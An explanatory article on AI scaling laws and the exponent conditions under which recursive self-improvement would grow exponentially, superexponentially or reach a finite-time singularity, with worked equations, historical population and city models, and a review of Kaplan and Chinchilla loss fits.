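# Scaling Laws and the Exponent Conditions for Runaway AI Progress

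## Scaling laws, feedback and the meaning of "singular"

Scaling laws are empirical relations between the resources used to train an AI system and the system's performance. The main inputs are computing power, training data, and algorithms that make better use of both. Performance has followed these inputs closely enough that researchers fit simple curves to the relation, usually power laws, and forecast from them. Once AI systems help with AI research, a better system helps to supply the inputs for its successor, and progress could run away or fade depending on the exponents of those power laws.

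The statistician I. J. Good made the original argument in 1965, in a paragraph that *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reproduces in full. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed every human at all intellectual activities could design better machines than humans could. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

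Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argue that an explosion is not certain. A machine that can improve its own design may still not produce one if ideas become harder to find as research proceeds, or if self-improvement requires an input that the machine cannot supply. Yudkowsky had already recast Good's thesis as a question of how large the returns are when a system reinvests its intelligence in becoming more intelligent. If most problems require exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance, reinvestment soon yields almost nothing.

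Some feedback already operates inside AI companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. The public cannot check most of the basis for that figure because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. The pace may also stay at its new level after roughly doubling once, and whether it keeps rising by itself depends on the exponents.

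### Power laws and elasticities

A power law has the form y = k · x^a, where x is the input, y is the output, k is a constant and a is the exponent. With an exponent of 0.5, quadrupling the input doubles the output, because 4^0.5 = 2. Quadrupling the output therefore takes 16 times the input. With an exponent of 1, quadrupling the input quadruples the output, and with an exponent of 2 it multiplies the output by 16. The constant k does not affect these ratios.

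Economists describe the same thing with elasticities. The elasticity of an output with respect to an input is the percentage change in the output caused by a one per cent change in the input, with all other inputs fixed. A power law's elasticity equals its exponent everywhere, so the law plots as a straight line on logarithmic axes, with the exponent as its slope. For other curves the elasticity changes from point to point. An exponent that fits the last few years of AI development may therefore be the local slope of a curve that bends later, and researchers have found cases where simple scaling laws break down.

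### Inputs, loss and capability

Training compute (C) is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Compute for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, according to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level. Data (D) is the amount of training material, usually counted in tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

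Algorithmic efficiency (A) is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in 2019. By 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic progress had cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2's predictions by a factor of 700. By this measure, A grew roughly 2.5-fold a year.

Effective compute is algorithmic efficiency times training compute, A × C. A developer who doubles algorithmic efficiency can train a model that would have needed twice the compute under the old methods. Scaling laws for training need this narrower meaning, but the term has others that are easy to confuse with it. Genewein and colleagues apply it to the whole stock of AI hardware. They multiply yearly growth of 1.5 times from better chips, 2.5 times from investment and 3 times from algorithms, and round the result down to tenfold a year.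 Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses it for the research labour that a fixed stock of computers can supply by running existing AI models.

The output that researchers track most closely is loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. Training lowers the loss, which developers usually report for data they kept out of the training set. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) gives some of the company's figures for an evaluation set drawn from its internal code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76, less than a quarter below GPT-3.5's, began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics.

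Loss cannot reach zero, because no model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows how low it can go. Loss also doesn't capture much of what a model can do. OpenAI points out that letting a model reason at length before it answers drastically improves its abilities without changing its loss.

Capability (I) is a number meant to summarise how well a system performs across many tasks. Individual benchmarks are poor long-run measures because models soon approach the maximum score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fits a statistical model that places the capabilities of AI systems and the difficulty of benchmarks on one scale, so systems can be compared even if they never took the same test. This method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, a common measure in the field. One could equally well use the exponential of the index, as Cunningham and colleagues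 do, which would change every exponent that involves capability.

### Scaling laws and feedback relations

A scaling law relates a model's performance to the inputs used to produce it. It has no time variable, so predicting the speed of progress also requires an assumption about how fast the inputs grow.

Suppose that capability is proportional to the square root of effective compute, and that investors pay for four times as much compute every year while algorithms don't improve. Capability then doubles every year. If the exponent were 3 instead of 0.5, capability would grow 64-fold every year. Growth is exponential in both cases, so capability remains finite at every date. This is true for any exponent in the scaling law, as long as the inputs grow at a steady percentage rate set from outside.

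A feedback relation describes how a better model in turn changes the supply of its inputs. A more capable model may speed up the search for better algorithms, which raises A. It may also earn revenue that pays for more chips, which raises C, or generate training data, which raises D.

The two relations work together in the case where AI systems do the algorithmic research while compute and data stay fixed. Under the square-root scaling law, capability is then proportional to A^0.5.

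| Speed of algorithmic progress, dA/dt | In terms of A alone | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to capability | A^0.5 | The percentage growth rate of A falls as A rises |
| Proportional to capability squared | A^1 | Exponential growth |
| Proportional to the fourth power of capability | A^2 | A reaches infinity at a finite date |

All three rows use the same scaling law and differ only in the feedback relation. Fixing the feedback and varying the scaling law can give the same three results. If the speed of progress is proportional to capability squared, scaling exponents of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 produce them in the same order.

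Cunningham and colleagues define the strength of a feedback loop as the product of the elasticities around it. If there are several loops, their strengths add. In one further loop, which does not pass through capability, past discoveries affect how easily researchers make the next ones. The elasticity of that loop has been well below one in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady progress has required more and more research effort.

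Scaling-law studies measure how capability responds to effective compute, which Cunningham and colleagues regard as the best-measured link in the feedback loop. They found almost no usable data on how research effort responds to capability. A scaling law that fits very well over many orders of magnitude therefore doesn't settle whether runaway progress will occur.

### Linear, exponential, superexponential and singular growth

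Growth is linear when a quantity gains the same amount each year. It is exponential when the quantity gains the same percentage each year, so every doubling takes the same time. In superexponential growth, the percentage rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

A quantity that keeps doubling reaches infinity in finite time only if its doubling times shrink fast enough. If successive doublings take one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total time grows without limit, and the quantity is finite at every date. If they take one year, half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on, infinitely many doublings fit inside two years. Mathematicians call the result a finite-time singularity. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) adopts a definition in which a singularity occurs when capability tends to infinity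 as time approaches some finite date T. The definition also covers a rarer case, in which capability stays finite at T but its rate of increase becomes unbounded.

Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Cunningham and colleagues use "self-sustaining acceleration" when the growth rate rises with the level of technology while outside inputs such as labour and compute stay fixed, and they reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth to infinity in finite time. Tadepalli uses "software intelligence explosion" for a self-sustaining acceleration and shows that, in the model at hand, this condition coincides with reaching infinity in finite time. The two coincide because the definition requires the growth rate to rise at a sustained proportional rate, however advanced the technology becomes, which rules out a weaker or temporary acceleration.

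The phrase "above one" is another source of confusion. Yudkowsky compares returns on intelligence with the neutron multiplication factor of a nuclear reactor, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. In the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, the factor was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. This growth was exponential, since each generation of neutrons took as long as the last. In growth models, by contrast, an elasticity of exactly one already gives exponential growth, and an elasticity that stays above one gives a singularity.

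A "singularity" in this sense is a property of an equation. In the example with halving doubling times, ten doublings multiply the starting level about a thousandfold and leave 17 hours of the two years. The equation then requires the eleventh doubling to take less than nine hours, while a large training run takes weeks or months. There would have been no reason to trust the equation long before that point. Genewein and colleagues expect that in natural finite systems in general, frictions reduce the growth rate far short of the singularity and the curve bends into an S. They add that people often use "the Singularity" loosely for any very rapid advance, including advances whose equations contain no singularity.

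A singular regime is a range of exponents in which the equations reach infinity. Such a regime can still matter a great deal in practice, because nothing in the feedback itself slows progress. The slowdown has to come from something outside the equations, such as limits on electricity or chip production, or the time that experiments take. The equations cannot be used to predict whether it comes after a twofold gain or a thousandfold one. Genewein and colleagues consider this unknown for the automation of AI research.

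### The marginal gain relation

Jafari and colleagues combine compute, data and algorithmic efficiency in a single relation for the rate of capability gain. In the notation above it reads:

dI/dt = k · I^q · C^α · D^β · A^γ

Here dI/dt is the rate at which capability I rises, and C, D and A are training compute, data and algorithmic efficiency. The elasticities of that rate with respect to C, D and A are α, β and γ. The parameter q is the direct effect of current capability on further gains, and the constant k sets the overall pace.

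The exponents α, β and γ resemble those of a scaling law, but they apply to the speed of improvement, whereas a scaling law applies to the level of capability. If α is 0.5, quadrupling compute and keeping it there doubles the speed at which capability rises. Using an exponent from a scaling-law study here without converting it first would be a mistake.

If q is zero and the inputs C, D and A grow exponentially for external reasons, the relation produces no singularity for any values of α, β and γ. Feedback enters through q and through any dependence of these inputs on capability, I. If each input is a power of I, the right-hand side becomes a constant times I^p, where p is the total feedback exponent. Capability then reaches infinity in finite time only if p exceeds one. Jafari and colleagues also state a shorter condition, that α + γ must exceed one, but this follows from the relation only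 under particular assumptions about how the inputs respond to capability.

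## When a growth equation reaches infinity in finite time

Once every input has become a power of capability, the marginal gain relation shrinks to a single equation:

dI/dt = a · I^p

Here a is a constant and p is the total feedback exponent. Solving the equation shows why the threshold is p = 1 and gives the date of the blow-up, the moment when the solution reaches infinity.

### Solving the power-law equation

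Dividing both sides by I^p and multiplying by dt puts capability on one side and time on the other:

I^(−p) dI = a dt

If p is exactly one, the left side integrates to a logarithm and the solution is I(t) = I(0) · e^(at), which is ordinary exponential growth. For any other p, integrating from time zero to time t gives

(I^(1−p) − I(0)^(1−p)) / (1−p) = a · t

and solving this for capability gives

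I(t) = [I(0)^(1−p) + (1−p) · a · t]^(1/(1−p))

When p is between zero and one, the bracket rises by the same amount every year and the outer exponent is positive, so capability grows like a power of time in the long run. That power is 2 if p is 0.5 and 5 if p is 0.8. Capability eventually passes any given level, but it is finite at every date.

With p above one, 1−p is negative. The bracket now falls by the same amount every year, and because the outer exponent is negative too, capability rises as the bracket falls. When the bracket reaches zero, capability is infinite. This happens at

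T = I(0)^(1−p) / (a · (p−1))

The growth rate at the start is a · I(0)^(p−1), so T equals 1 / [(p−1) × initial growth rate]. If capability initially grows at 50% a year and p is 1.2, it reaches infinity in 10 years. With p at 1.1 it takes 20 years, and with p at 1.02 it takes 100. An exponent barely above one therefore still leads to infinity in finite time, but not necessarily soon. Jafari and colleagues also use the formula as an upper bound, since capability that always grows at least as fast as a · I^p, with p above one, reaches infinity no later than T.

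### Three exponents compared

The table shows three systems that start at a capability of 1 with a coefficient of 0.5 a year, so all three begin growing at the same rate.

| Year | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 12 | 32 |
| 9 | 25 | 90 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

The columns diverge because their doubling times change differently. Under the power-law equation, each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. That is 15% longer for p = 0.8, the same for p = 1, and about 13% shorter for p = 1.2. When p = 1.2, the first doubling takes 1.3 years, and the infinite series of shrinking doubling times adds up to ten years, which matches the date found earlier. The first ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, take seven and a half years, and the infinitely many doublings after them take the remaining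 two and a half.

Early data barely distinguish the cases. If an exponential is drawn through the first and last observations from two years of the p = 1.2 system, it never differs from the true curve by more than about 3% during those two years. Any statistical test for p has to detect a difference of that size in noisy measurements. By year ten, the exponential reaches about 265, while the true curve reaches infinity.

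Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives an example of superexponential growth without a singularity, in which a measure grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, then after t months the measure follows e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date.

### Osgood's test

Ord's example does not fit the power-law equation for any p, so it needs a more general test. Let the speed of progress be any positive function of capability, dI/dt = f(I). At level I, a small gain dI takes a time of dI / f(I). Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives the time needed for the whole climb:

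T = ∫ dI / f(I), taken from I(0) to infinity

Capability reaches infinity at T if the integral is finite and never reaches it otherwise. W. F. Osgood established this criterion in 1898, according to *An Osgood's criterion for a semilinear stochastic differential equation* (2014). For f(I) = a · I^p, the integral is finite exactly when p exceeds one, and its value is the blow-up time derived above.

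The test also settles cases between exponential growth and a singularity. Ord considers f(I) = I · log I, for which the test's integral is infinite. Capability then grows doubly exponentially, meaning that its logarithm grows exponentially. The elasticity of this f with respect to I is 1 + 1/log I, which is above one whenever I is above 1, so an elasticity above one everywhere does not guarantee a singularity. It does if the elasticity stays above one by a fixed margin, as in the power-law equation, where p is constant. If the elasticity falls towards one, the outcome depends on how fast it falls. With f(I) = I · (log I)², the elasticity is 1 + 2/log I, which also falls towards one, but the integral is finite and capability reaches infinity in finite time.

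If growth follows a power law and p is drawn at random, the chance of landing on this borderline case is negligible. Ord replies that the power law is itself an assumption and that I · log I could arise naturally. If I is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of the community's size because they learn from one another, their joint output is proportional to I · log I. But Ord concedes that the borderline zone is narrow, and that the system could easily be pushed out of it if ideas become harder to find or researchers duplicate one another's work.

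Measurements over a finite range cannot show whether capability will reach infinity in finite time without an assumption about growth beyond that range. Under all these equations, the time needed to reach any finite level is finite, so the answer depends on the part of the integral above the highest level observed. Ord still counts an elasticity above one over some range as limited evidence for an explosion, and suggests also tracking how the elasticity changes. The test also requires f to stay positive. If f falls to zero at some level, capability stops growing there, whatever the elasticity was at lower levels.

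### Coefficients that change over time

So far the coefficient has been constant. In practice it includes whatever affects progress from outside the feedback loop, such as budgets that investors set for their own reasons, and these change over time. The equation becomes

dI/dt = a(t) · f(I)

Dividing by f(I) and integrating shows that Osgood's integral, taken from the initial capability to the current one, always equals the coefficient accumulated since the start. Ceballos-Lira, Macías-Díaz and Villa (2010), in *A generalization of Osgood's test and a comparison criterion for integral equations with noise*, prove that the solution blows up when the accumulated coefficient equals the whole integral, and that it never blows up if the accumulated coefficient never reaches that value.

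For p = 1.2 and a starting level of 1, the whole integral is 5. A constant coefficient of 0.5 a year accumulates to 5 in ten years, giving the same blow-up date as before. If the coefficient fades as 0.5 · e^(−0.05t), the blow-up is delayed until about year 14. If it fades as 0.5 · e^(−0.2t), it never accumulates to more than 2.5, and capability levels off at 32. So an exponent above one does not guarantee a singularity when outside conditions get steadily worse.

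Capability can also reach infinity in finite time when p is one or less, but only if the coefficient accumulates without limit by that date, because the whole integral is infinite. A coefficient that is bounded, or that grows exponentially, accumulates only a finite amount by any date. Jafari and colleagues accordingly assume a bounded coefficient in their result that p ≤ 1 prevents a blow-up. The coefficient a(t) = 1/(10 − t) breaks that assumption and accumulates without limit as year ten approaches. With p = 1 and a starting level of 1, capability equals 10/(10 − t) and reaches infinity in year ten. With p = 0, capability has no effect on its own growth but still reaches infinity in year ten, though it grows more slowly.

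When p = 1, capability becomes infinite in finite time only if the coefficient a(t) diverges fast enough. With a(t) = 1/√(10 − t), the integral of the coefficient up to year ten is only about 6.3, so capability reaches a finite level of about 560 that year, while its rate of increase becomes infinite. Jafari and colleagues' definition of a singularity also covers this rarer kind.

The most obvious source of a diverging coefficient is another feedback loop. Jafari and colleagues give capital its own growth equation, in which the stock of capital can reach infinity in finite time if the returns on reinvesting it rise with its size. If that capital paid for compute, the coefficient in the capability equation would diverge too. An analyst who measured only the loop through capability and found p below one would then miss the loop causing the divergence.

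### A fixed time between generations

All these equations assume that capability feeds back on itself continuously. In them, an AI system that becomes 1% better at research immediately speeds up research, which immediately starts producing further gains. In reality, a developer has to turn an improvement into a working system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time for one cycle of this feedback the generation time and argues that it determines whether a singularity is possible.

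Let I_n be capability after n generations, and let each generation add an amount that depends on the level already reached:

I_(n+1) = I_n + f(I_n)

If every generation takes six months, 20 generations fit into ten years. Capability starts finite and rises by 20 finite amounts, so it is still finite after ten years. The same holds for any date, however steeply the gain per generation, f(I), rises with capability I. If each generation adds I², a rule that gives a singularity in continuous time, capability grows doubly exponentially. If each adds e^I, capability grows far faster, but its curve still has no vertical asymptote, meaning there is no finite date at which capability goes to infinity.

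Suppose the p = 1.2 system from the table improves in six-month steps, each adding half a year's progress at the rate set by its capability at the start of the step. After five years its capability is about 16, compared with 32 for the continuous system. After nine years the figures are about 620 and 100,000. At year ten, when the continuous equation reaches infinity, the stepwise system is at about 2,400. Its growth is still superexponential, since each step multiplies capability by a larger factor than the last. With shorter steps, it would stay close to the continuous curve for longer.

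Ord's conclusion holds even if improvements overlap and many teams work at once, so that AI development doesn't proceed in separate generations. It also applies to the equation dI/dt = f(I(t − T)), in which capability I rises smoothly but the speed of progress depends on the level a fixed time T earlier. During any interval of length T, the speed depends only on levels reached before the interval began, which are finite. Capability is therefore still finite at the end of the interval, and the same reasoning applies to the next one.

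This also limits the rule about shrinking doubling times. With a fixed generation time, the average doubling time within a generation can still fall towards zero, because each generation may contain more doublings than the last. But a generation's doublings all arrive together at its end, so only finitely many can happen before any given date.

### Shrinking generation times

A singularity becomes possible again if the generations get shorter. Ord proves that one then occurs if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many generations fit before some date, and the gains add up to infinity.

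The first condition is the harder one to meet, because even enormous gains per generation cannot make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, the generation times have no finite sum, like doubling times that shrink in the same way. There is then no singularity, even if every generation multiplies capability by two to the power of its current level. If the nth generation instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, the generation times have a finite sum. Capability then reaches infinity in finite time even if the nth generation adds only 1/n to it, because those gains have no finite sum.

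Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Any minimum generation time, however short, rules out a singularity. Among the loops that improve AI, developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology takes decades, improving the training of the underlying model takes months, and changing the software around a finished model takes seconds. The fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes a system good at AI research, so they would probably run out of gains if everything else stayed the same.

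If each generation multiplies capability by the same factor, Ord expects the growth rate to rise while AI shortens generation times, then stay constant at a higher level once they reach their minimum. Growth would be superexponential only while the rate was rising, and capability would eventually level off near some upper limit. The equation that reaches infinity in finite time could describe the period of rising growth rates well but fail afterward. The length of that period depends on how far generation times can fall, so Ord suggests requiring leading AI developers to report them.

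The argument is mathematically sound, and the premise of a floor is hard to dispute for anything that involves training runs or experiments. But it is less reassuring than the word "impossible" might suggest, because capability in the stepwise example still rose 2,400-fold in ten years. Ord notes that AI assistance could be dangerous even if it only made progress ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, since each year would then bring a decade of human-only progress.

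### Earlier finite-time singularities

In 1960, long before anyone applied the power-law equation to language models, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted it to the human population. They proposed that people, who can communicate and cooperate, become more productive as their numbers rise, so that the growth rate increases with population. Biologists usually assumed the opposite, that crowding slows a population's growth. The fit, to 24 estimates of world population going back some two thousand years, implied p of almost exactly 2 and a blow-up in late 2026, give or take five and a half years. They named Friday 13 November 2026, von Foerster's birthday, as doomsday.

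The typical error of the fit was only about 7% over two millennia, but the fit did not last. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026), published on the predicted day, reports that population growth peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963 and that the actual population fell below the equation's figure around 1993. The peak rate was well above the roughly 1.6% that the equation gave for 1963, so for three decades the population data showed little sign that growth had left the path to infinity. By 2020 the equation gave more than 25 billion people, while the United Nations estimate for 2024 was about 8.2 billion. Fertility had changed, and the equation did not include it.

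Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, applied similar mathematics to AI itself, and derived the exponent from a mechanism where von Foerster and colleagues had fitted it to data. Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. Solomonoff assumed that spending R a year on artificial researchers adds R · x to the community, and that x grows at a percentage rate proportional to c. Both quantities start at 1. Combining the two assumptions gives

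dc/dt = A · (c² − 1)/2 + R

where A is set so that an unchanged community would double computing power per dollar every four years. For large c the square dominates, so p is effectively 2, and the community becomes infinite in finite time for any positive spending. Cutting R from 1 to 0.01 delays the date from less than five years to about 21 but does not remove it.

Solomonoff did not take this "infinity point" literally and warned that infinities in science usually mark where the equations stop being valid. He thought the weakest part was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, which had so far depended on radically new technologies such as the transistor and the integrated circuit. His forecast was more modest, at least 100-fold growth in the 11 years that the equation needed to reach infinity at one of the intermediate spending levels. The model meets Ord's main condition,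 because the time needed to double computing power shrinks as the community grows. Like the others, it would fail once that doubling time fell to the minimum time a new generation of chips requires.

Cities supplied a third case, with measured exponents. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, compared cities of different sizes and found that wealth and innovation rise more than proportionally with population, with exponents of about 1.1 to 1.3. New patents in American cities had an exponent of 1.27, so a city twice as large produced about 2.4 times as many. Infrastructure such as roads and cables had exponents near 0.8. They then assumed that a city spends its resources partly on maintaining its inhabitants, at a cost proportional to population N, and partly on adding new ones:

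dN/dt = b · N^β − m · N

Here β is the exponent of the resource that drives growth, and b and m are constants. With β below one, maintenance catches up with resources and the population levels off. With β above one, a city that starts below the size where the two terms balance shrinks, and one that starts above it grows to infinity in finite time. The power-law equation without a maintenance term has no such threshold.

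Bettencourt and colleagues add that the singularity never arrives, because resources are limited. A city can avoid stagnation or collapse only through major innovations that change the constants and restart the process, and these have to come at ever shorter intervals. Their growth equation also describes one city over time using an exponent measured across many cities at one time, a step that later evidence calls into question. *Scaling trajectories of cities* finds that, in Swedish data, wages rise considerably more with population as a given city grows than they do from smaller cities to larger ones. The two exponents are therefore different, and a growth equation needs the one measured over time.

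## How training loss falls with compute and data

AI researchers have measured exponents for training loss longer and more carefully than for any other output. The most widely used formula makes loss depend on two inputs:

L = L∞ + a/N^m + b/D^n

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), proposed the formula L = L∞ + a/N^m + b/D^n for the loss L. N is the number of parameters, which are the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. L∞ is the floor set by the unpredictability of text. The term a/N^m is the penalty for limited model size, and b/D^n is the penalty for limited training data. More resources can reduce only the excess loss, L − L∞.

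### The best split of a compute budget

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are used to make the prediction, and about four more are used to work out how to correct the parameters. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes C ≈ 6ND operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more text.

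Suppose the developer makes the model 1% larger and pays for it with 1% fewer tokens. The size term falls by about m per cent of its value, and the data term rises by about n per cent of its value. At the best split these changes cancel:

m · a/N^m = n · b/D^n

N^m is then proportional to D^n. Replacing D with C/(6N) makes N^(m+n) proportional to C^n, which gives

N ∝ C^(n/(m+n)) and D ∝ C^(m/(m+n))

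Putting these back into the loss formula, both terms shrink at the same rate:

L − L∞ ∝ C^(−s), with s = mn/(m+n)

Equivalently, 1/s = 1/m + 1/n. The compute exponent s is always smaller than either m or n, and is half their value when they are equal, because enlarging the model and training on more data both use compute.

Hoffmann and colleagues published exponents of m = 0.34 and n = 0.28, which give an s of about 0.15. Using ten times the compute leaves 10^(−0.15), or about 70%, of the excess loss. Halving the excess loss takes about 90 times the compute, and halving it twice takes roughly 8,000 times.

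### Kaplan, Chinchilla and the correction

In the first large study, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models at OpenAI with up to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They fitted the loss to one input at a time, when the other inputs were not limiting it. Their formulas had no floor, so the exponents apply to the whole loss. The exponents were 0.076 for model size, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for optimally spent compute. Straight lines on logarithmic axes fitted well over many orders of magnitude, although Kaplan and colleagues noted that the lines must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

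"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommended spending extra compute mostly on model size, with the number of parameters N growing as C^0.73, where C is compute. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model 5.5 times as large and train it on 1.8 times as much text. Developers largely followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, yet both were trained on about 300 billion tokens, less than two per parameter.

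Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split of compute between model size and data in three ways. First, they trained models of each size for four different lengths of time and recorded which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets, varied the model size within each, and found the size at the lowest point of the resulting loss curve. Third, they fitted the loss formula to all the runs. The three methods gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 for N as a function of C, so size and data should grow at about the same rate.

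They then tested the prediction by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters. It answered 67.6% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), dividing compute between parameters and data in this better way helped as much as using 1.75 times the compute for models of GPT-2's scale, and 4 times the compute for the largest models of 2022.

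But the published exponents contained an error. At Chinchilla's budget, the fitted formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other two methods gave about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the results of 245 training runs from the colours and positions of dots in a published figure, excluded five outliers and fitted the formula again. They found m = 0.348, n = 0.366 and a floor of 1.82, compared with 1.69 in Hoffmann and colleagues' fit.

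The original search for the best fit stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the training runs instead of adding them up. The resulting values were small enough to trigger the software's stopping rule. The same fault made the confidence intervals far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that intervals that narrow would have required some 600,000 training runs. Rounding added to the error, since cutting the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 raises the predicted data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

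The correction raises s only from 0.15 to 0.18, but it reduces the increase in compute needed to halve the excess loss from about 90-fold to about 49-fold.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the gap between Kaplan's and Chinchilla's results to Kaplan's learning-rate schedule, which makes corrections smaller as training proceeds. Every Kaplan run used a schedule meant for about 130 billion tokens, so results taken partway through made short training look worse than it was. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) found that the schedule made little difference in small experiments. They attributed most of the gap to Kaplan leaving out embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers that the network can process. These parameters are a negligible share of a large model but a big share of a small one, and most of Kaplan's models were small.

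Pearce and Song generated artificial training runs from the corrected Chinchilla formula, then analysed them using Kaplan's model sizes and way of counting. The exponent for model size was 0.78, or 0.74 with Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They also trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they excluded the embeddings. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) also reproduced Kaplan's result, using Kaplan's batch size and learning-rate schedule and leaving the output layer out of the count.

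The missing floor explains much of the difference in how fast loss falls with compute. If a curve has a floor, the elasticity of the whole loss equals s times the share of the loss above the floor. With a floor of 1.82 and s = 0.18, the elasticity is 0.07 when the loss is 3.0 and 0.05 when it is 2.5. Kaplan's 0.050 is therefore a plausible local elasticity of such a curve. The elasticity keeps falling, to about 0.014 at Chinchilla's model size and data, where ten times the compute would lower the whole loss by less than 3%.

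### Fits from 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work on text has reanalyzed Chinchilla's training runs. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the published parameter counts differed by up to 15.2% from those implied by the models' listed designs. The choice of count barely changed the fitted exponents, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter. But shifting every model's count up or down by as much as 40 million parameters moved m anywhere between 0.20 and 0.48, because the shift distorts the counts of small models much more than those of large ones.

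These exponents rest on less evidence than one might expect from the number of papers. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) refits five published sets of training runs. For Chinchilla, it still uses the data that Besiroglu and colleagues read off a figure, because DeepMind never released the raw results. The fitting method has hardly changed either. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which starts a numerical search from 4,500 combinations of initial guesses and keeps the best fit.

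An exponent can remain uncertain even when the curve fits the data very closely. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports compute exponents with 95% confidence intervals of at most ±0.001, but these intervals reflect only the scatter of one set of runs around one curve. The exponents from the two analyses of Chinchilla differ by more than 20 times that margin.

The exponents differ for other kinds of data. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) assumed that m and n were equal and found a value of 0.353 for both on C4, a collection of web text. *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026), which models measurements of individual cells, found m = 0.81 and n = 0.57. For simulated particle collisions, *Predict before you train* (2026) found a size exponent of 0.225, with a plausible range from 0.14 to 0.29.

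| Fit | m | n | s | Excess removed by 10× compute | Compute to halve excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, text | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 30% | 90× |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, same text | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.18 | 34% | 49× |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, web text | 0.353 | 0.353 | 0.18 | 33% | 51× |
| *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 54% | 8× |

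For text, 0.18 is the best-supported value of s. If compute grows fourfold a year and developers always split it well, the excess loss falls by about 22% a year and halves in just under three years. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) notes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before. With s at 0.18, a 70-fold increase in compute, split well, removes slightly more than half of the excess loss.

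The amount of excess loss that remains is less certain than the rate at which it falls. For a model of Chinchilla's size trained on the same amount of text, the original formula gives an excess of 0.23 and the corrected one gives 0.16. Most of that gap comes from the two formulas' different floors.

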